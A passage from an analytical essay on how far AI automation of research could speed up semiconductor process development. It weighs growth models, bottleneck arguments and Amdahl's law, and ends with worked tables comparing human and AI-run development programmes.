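The limits may matter sooner than this suggests. Forethought estimates that chips could improve about 100-fold within the current paradigm, and about a millionfold before reaching a physical limit on the energy that ordinary computing needs. With r at 3, a 100-fold gain takes a little over two doublings of cumulative research. An AI that worked this fast would soon exhaust that gain, and further progress would need a different kind of chip, probably with new materials and new machines.

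I have more doubts about step 2 than about the rest.

Multiplying 5 by 0.6 means assuming that thinking can always substitute for wafers. Doubling the thinking ten times, with no extra wafers or tools, would then double computing per dollar 30 times, a billionfold improvement. Davidson and colleagues don't believe this, since it is a thousand times Forethought's own limit. The 60% comes from a period when researchers, wafers and tools all grew together, so it is weak evidence of what happens when only one of them grows.

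METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) takes the opposite view of bottlenecks, for AI research instead of chips. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, deliberately made the conservative assumption that fast work can't make up for slow work at all. If AI does a fraction f of the work almost instantly, Amdahl's law then gives

speed-up = 1/(1 − f)

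With f at 60%, hardware research would go at most 2.5 times as fast. The same 60% therefore leads to unlimited progress under one assumption and a 2.5-fold speed-up under the other, though this comparison is rough because the 60% is a share of inputs, which need not equal a share of time. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) treats the strength of bottlenecks as something to measure, along with the share of research tasks that AI performs and how productive it is at them.

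For process development, the speed-up probably lies between the two. Thinking can make some wafer runs unnecessary but can't replace the rest, and nobody has measured how many could be avoided.

### Reading r off Moore's law

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists estimated that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as much research effort as it did in the early 1970s. They measured effort by dividing the industry's research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so the measure includes spending on wafers and tools.

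The 18-fold rise in effort is consistent with a high value of r, although it seems to count against a feedback loop. At one doubling every two years, density doubled about 21 times between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, while effort doubled a little over four times. Dividing 21 by the number of effort doublings gives about 5, the value Davidson and colleagues start from.

However, both quantities grew steadily over time, and r is only the ratio of their growth rates. If learning cycles alone had set the pace of Moore's law and the extra researchers had achieved nothing, density would still have doubled every two years and r would still be 5. Under the same assumption, r would be 10 if the industry had increased its research effort half as fast. The extra researchers surely achieved a good deal, because each generation was harder to make than the last, but the ratio can't show how much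 of the progress more thinking alone would have produced.

The gaps between nodes are also inconclusive. When Chiang ran research at TSMC in the late 1990s, his rivals took two years to develop a process generation. TSMC's N2 came three years after N3. Over that period, the number of transistors on a leading processor grew by a factor of thousands, and engineers got far better computers to work with. So more computing power alone did not bring new generations sooner. But the engineers thought no faster than before, and a process now has many more steps, so the gap might have been even longer without better computers.

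Computing per dollar is also a poor measure of process development, because chips can improve while the process stays the same. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, Nvidia could not shrink the node between its Hopper and Blackwell generations of AI chips, and much of Blackwell's extra performance came from making the chip bigger. An r of 5 for computing per dollar therefore combines gains from new processes with gains from chip design, and AI could speed up design far more easily than process development.

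Inference Magazine gives several reasons to expect slow automation of chip research. Companies keep their processes secret, so only TSMC could automate what TSMC does. Much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice, and nobody has a clear view of all the steps. The magazine counters that people are bad at foreseeing ways around a bottleneck, and gives AlphaFold as an example. Secrecy is also a weaker obstacle if TSMC itself runs the AI, as it presumably would.

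### Lags that more researchers cannot remove

Forethought counts chip technology as "virtual" because its definition covers only the cognitive work. In the same article, it acknowledges that hardware experiments have to happen in the physical world, and partly for that reason it expects AI to automate chip research later than software research. It estimates that bringing new technology into chip factories would take months, and that printing a stock of new chips would take "many months".

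Those lags fit a new chip design on an existing process, or a modest change to a process, but are too short for a whole new node. Risk production alone took TSMC about a year each for N5 and N2, after years of integration. A reader objected that improvements at ASML presumably take longer than months because they often require new fabs, and the authors agreed.

A minimum time per generation changes the shape of growth as well as its speed. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes AI first shortening each generation, which raises the growth rate. Once generations reach a minimum length, growth settles into a steady but much faster exponential, as it did for Yudkowsky's software engineers once their wafers had a fixed running time. The growth rate can therefore stop rising even when r is well above 1, because the equation for K has no term for the time an experiment takes.

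*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) makes a related criticism of the standard growth models. These models allow for diminishing returns, but they still assume that enough researchers could make technology advance arbitrarily fast. Trammell, head of economics at the research institute Epoch AI, gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers using today's tools could do this in ten minutes, because improvements need several rounds of testing.

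Trammell's remedy is to cap the useful amount of research at whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the "parallelization technology" that lets them work at the same time. Three outcomes are then possible:

- If that technology improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers, the standard result survives.
- If it improves more slowly than the supply of researchers but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later.
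- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely.

Trammell's example of such a technology is a production-line simulator accurate enough to allow parallel testing. Chipmakers are trying to build one, and they already use wafer splits and short loops for the same purpose. Trammell does not estimate how fast any of these methods improves for chips, and he says researchers have barely studied the question.

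Overall AI progress might accelerate even if process development did not. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that make one another more productive, and in which higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation where AI automates all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. Infinite growth is a sign that the model omits something, but the simulation suggests that chips need not be the main driver of the acceleration.

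The economic loop would also bring more money into chip development, which would pay for extra wafers and spare machines. In the simulation, bottlenecks do not overturn the result if task automation advances fast enough. But machines already do nearly all the wafer processing in a fab, so automating more tasks would not shorten a furnace step or an etch.

### The lower estimates

The Samsung engineer starts from forecasts that the industry's output will grow by 7% a year and its output of advanced chips (7 nanometres and below) by 14%. An AI that did all office work at ten times human speed would raise annual growth to 8.4–9.1% for the industry and 16.8–18.2% for advanced chips. After three years, output of advanced chips would be 59 to 65% above today's level instead of 48%.

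The 20 to 30% figure is the engineer's guess, not a calculation from the bottlenecks, and it measures capacity. A company could develop a much better process without starting more wafers, and the figure would not change. The figure could also rise if ASML and fab builders got faster but process engineers did not.

One of the engineer's conditions for changing this view is that AI helps ASML raise its output from about 65 EUV scanners a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML's existing plans could take it a third of the way by 2028 without superhuman AI, which suggests that a lack of orders has partly limited output.

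In a post based on experience with chip projects, Chen says that design problems that used to take weeks to fix, or a whole quarter in bad cases, now often take days, and messy ones a week or two. Many advanced chips could therefore take six to nine months to build. Chen attributes the change to faster testing and less waiting for people, and does not name AI as the cause. Chen also gives no data and names no projects.

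In Wang's breakdown of a custom chip project, better thinking could cut the total time to about one third at most, and Wang's most optimistic scenario only halves it. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip took nine months just to reach tape-out. Six to nine months is therefore believable for designing a chip but very fast for the whole project.

Chen also expects the turnaround time for test chips to fall from months towards days. That may be possible for simple chips, but not on a leading-edge process, where today's machines take at least two to four weeks to process a wafer.

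### A three-year programme in three versions

The formula for development time can turn these arguments into numbers for a process. The example below is a programme that takes human engineers 156 weeks, or three years, and it begins once the basic ideas exist. It leaves out the earlier research and the building of fabs. The inputs for the human programme are:

- **Ten rounds in sequence.** Chiang counted about six full cycles in the late 1990s, when processes were much simpler.
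- **Three weeks of thinking per round**, as in the earlier example.
- **Eleven weeks for each wafer run.** This is between the 17 weeks of ordinary 2-nanometre production and the seven that Rapidus gives for a top-priority lot in a conventional fab.
- **One week of measurement per round.**
- **Six weeks for a final reliability test of 1,000 hours**, which the company waits for before it starts selling chips.

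The total is 10 × 15 + 6 = 156 weeks. In the first version, the AI thinks instantly and changes nothing else. In the second, it also halves the number of rounds, and the company pays for enough spare machines to cut each wafer run to three weeks. The third is the same as the second, except that the process needs a new machine.

| | Human engineers | Instant thinking | Fewer rounds and shorter queues too | The same, with a new machine |
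|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Thinking per round (weeks) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wafer run (weeks) | 11 | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Measurement per round (weeks) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reliability test (weeks) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Waiting for the machine (weeks) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 78 |
| **Total (weeks)** | **156** | **126** | **26** | **104** |
| **Speed-up** | – | **1.2** | **6** | **1.5** |

Thinking takes 19% of the programme's time, so by Amdahl's law, making it instant with no other change would make the programme 1.24 times as fast. This 24% gain falls within the Samsung engineer's 20 to 30%, but that figure is for chip output, so the match is a coincidence.

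The sixfold speed-up depends on the two inputs that nobody outside the chipmakers can check. The next table varies them, assuming instant thinking and no new machine.

| Rounds still needed | 11-week wafer runs | 7-week wafer runs | 3-week wafer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 8.7 |

There is fairly good evidence that wafer runs could be much shorter. There is much less evidence on how many full-flow rounds a better experimenter could skip, so eight may be as good a guess as five.

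Spare machines also account for part of the sixfold gain. Human engineers on the same uncrowded line would need 10 × 7 + 6 = 76 weeks, so spare machines alone, which a company could buy today, would double their speed. The AI then reduces the time from 76 weeks to 26, about a threefold speed-up.

The third version assumes that the new machine is ready 90 weeks after the programme starts and that the last 40% of the rounds need it. The 90 weeks is slightly optimistic, because Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* lists about two years as the time needed to upgrade a fab significantly. Human engineers finish their first six rounds in exactly 90 weeks, so they don't wait. The AI finishes its first three in 12 weeks, waits 78 weeks for the machine, and then needs 14 weeks for two more rounds and the reliability test.

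The machine therefore doesn't delay the human team, but it makes the AI's programme four times as long. If the AI also halved the time needed to get the machine ready, the programme would take 59 weeks. If the company had ordered the machine a year before the programme began, the programme would take 52 weeks. Ordering early works only if somebody has already developed the machine. High-NA scanners took about three years to get from the first research machine to partial production. With a wait that long, the human team would need 222 weeks and the AI 170, so the AI would be only 1.3 times as fast.

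Chipmakers normally plan around machines they can buy, so the second version is the better guide for the first few nodes. At 26 weeks per node, however, chipmakers would soon reach the limits of existing machines, and later programmes would look more like the third version unless toolmaking had also sped up.
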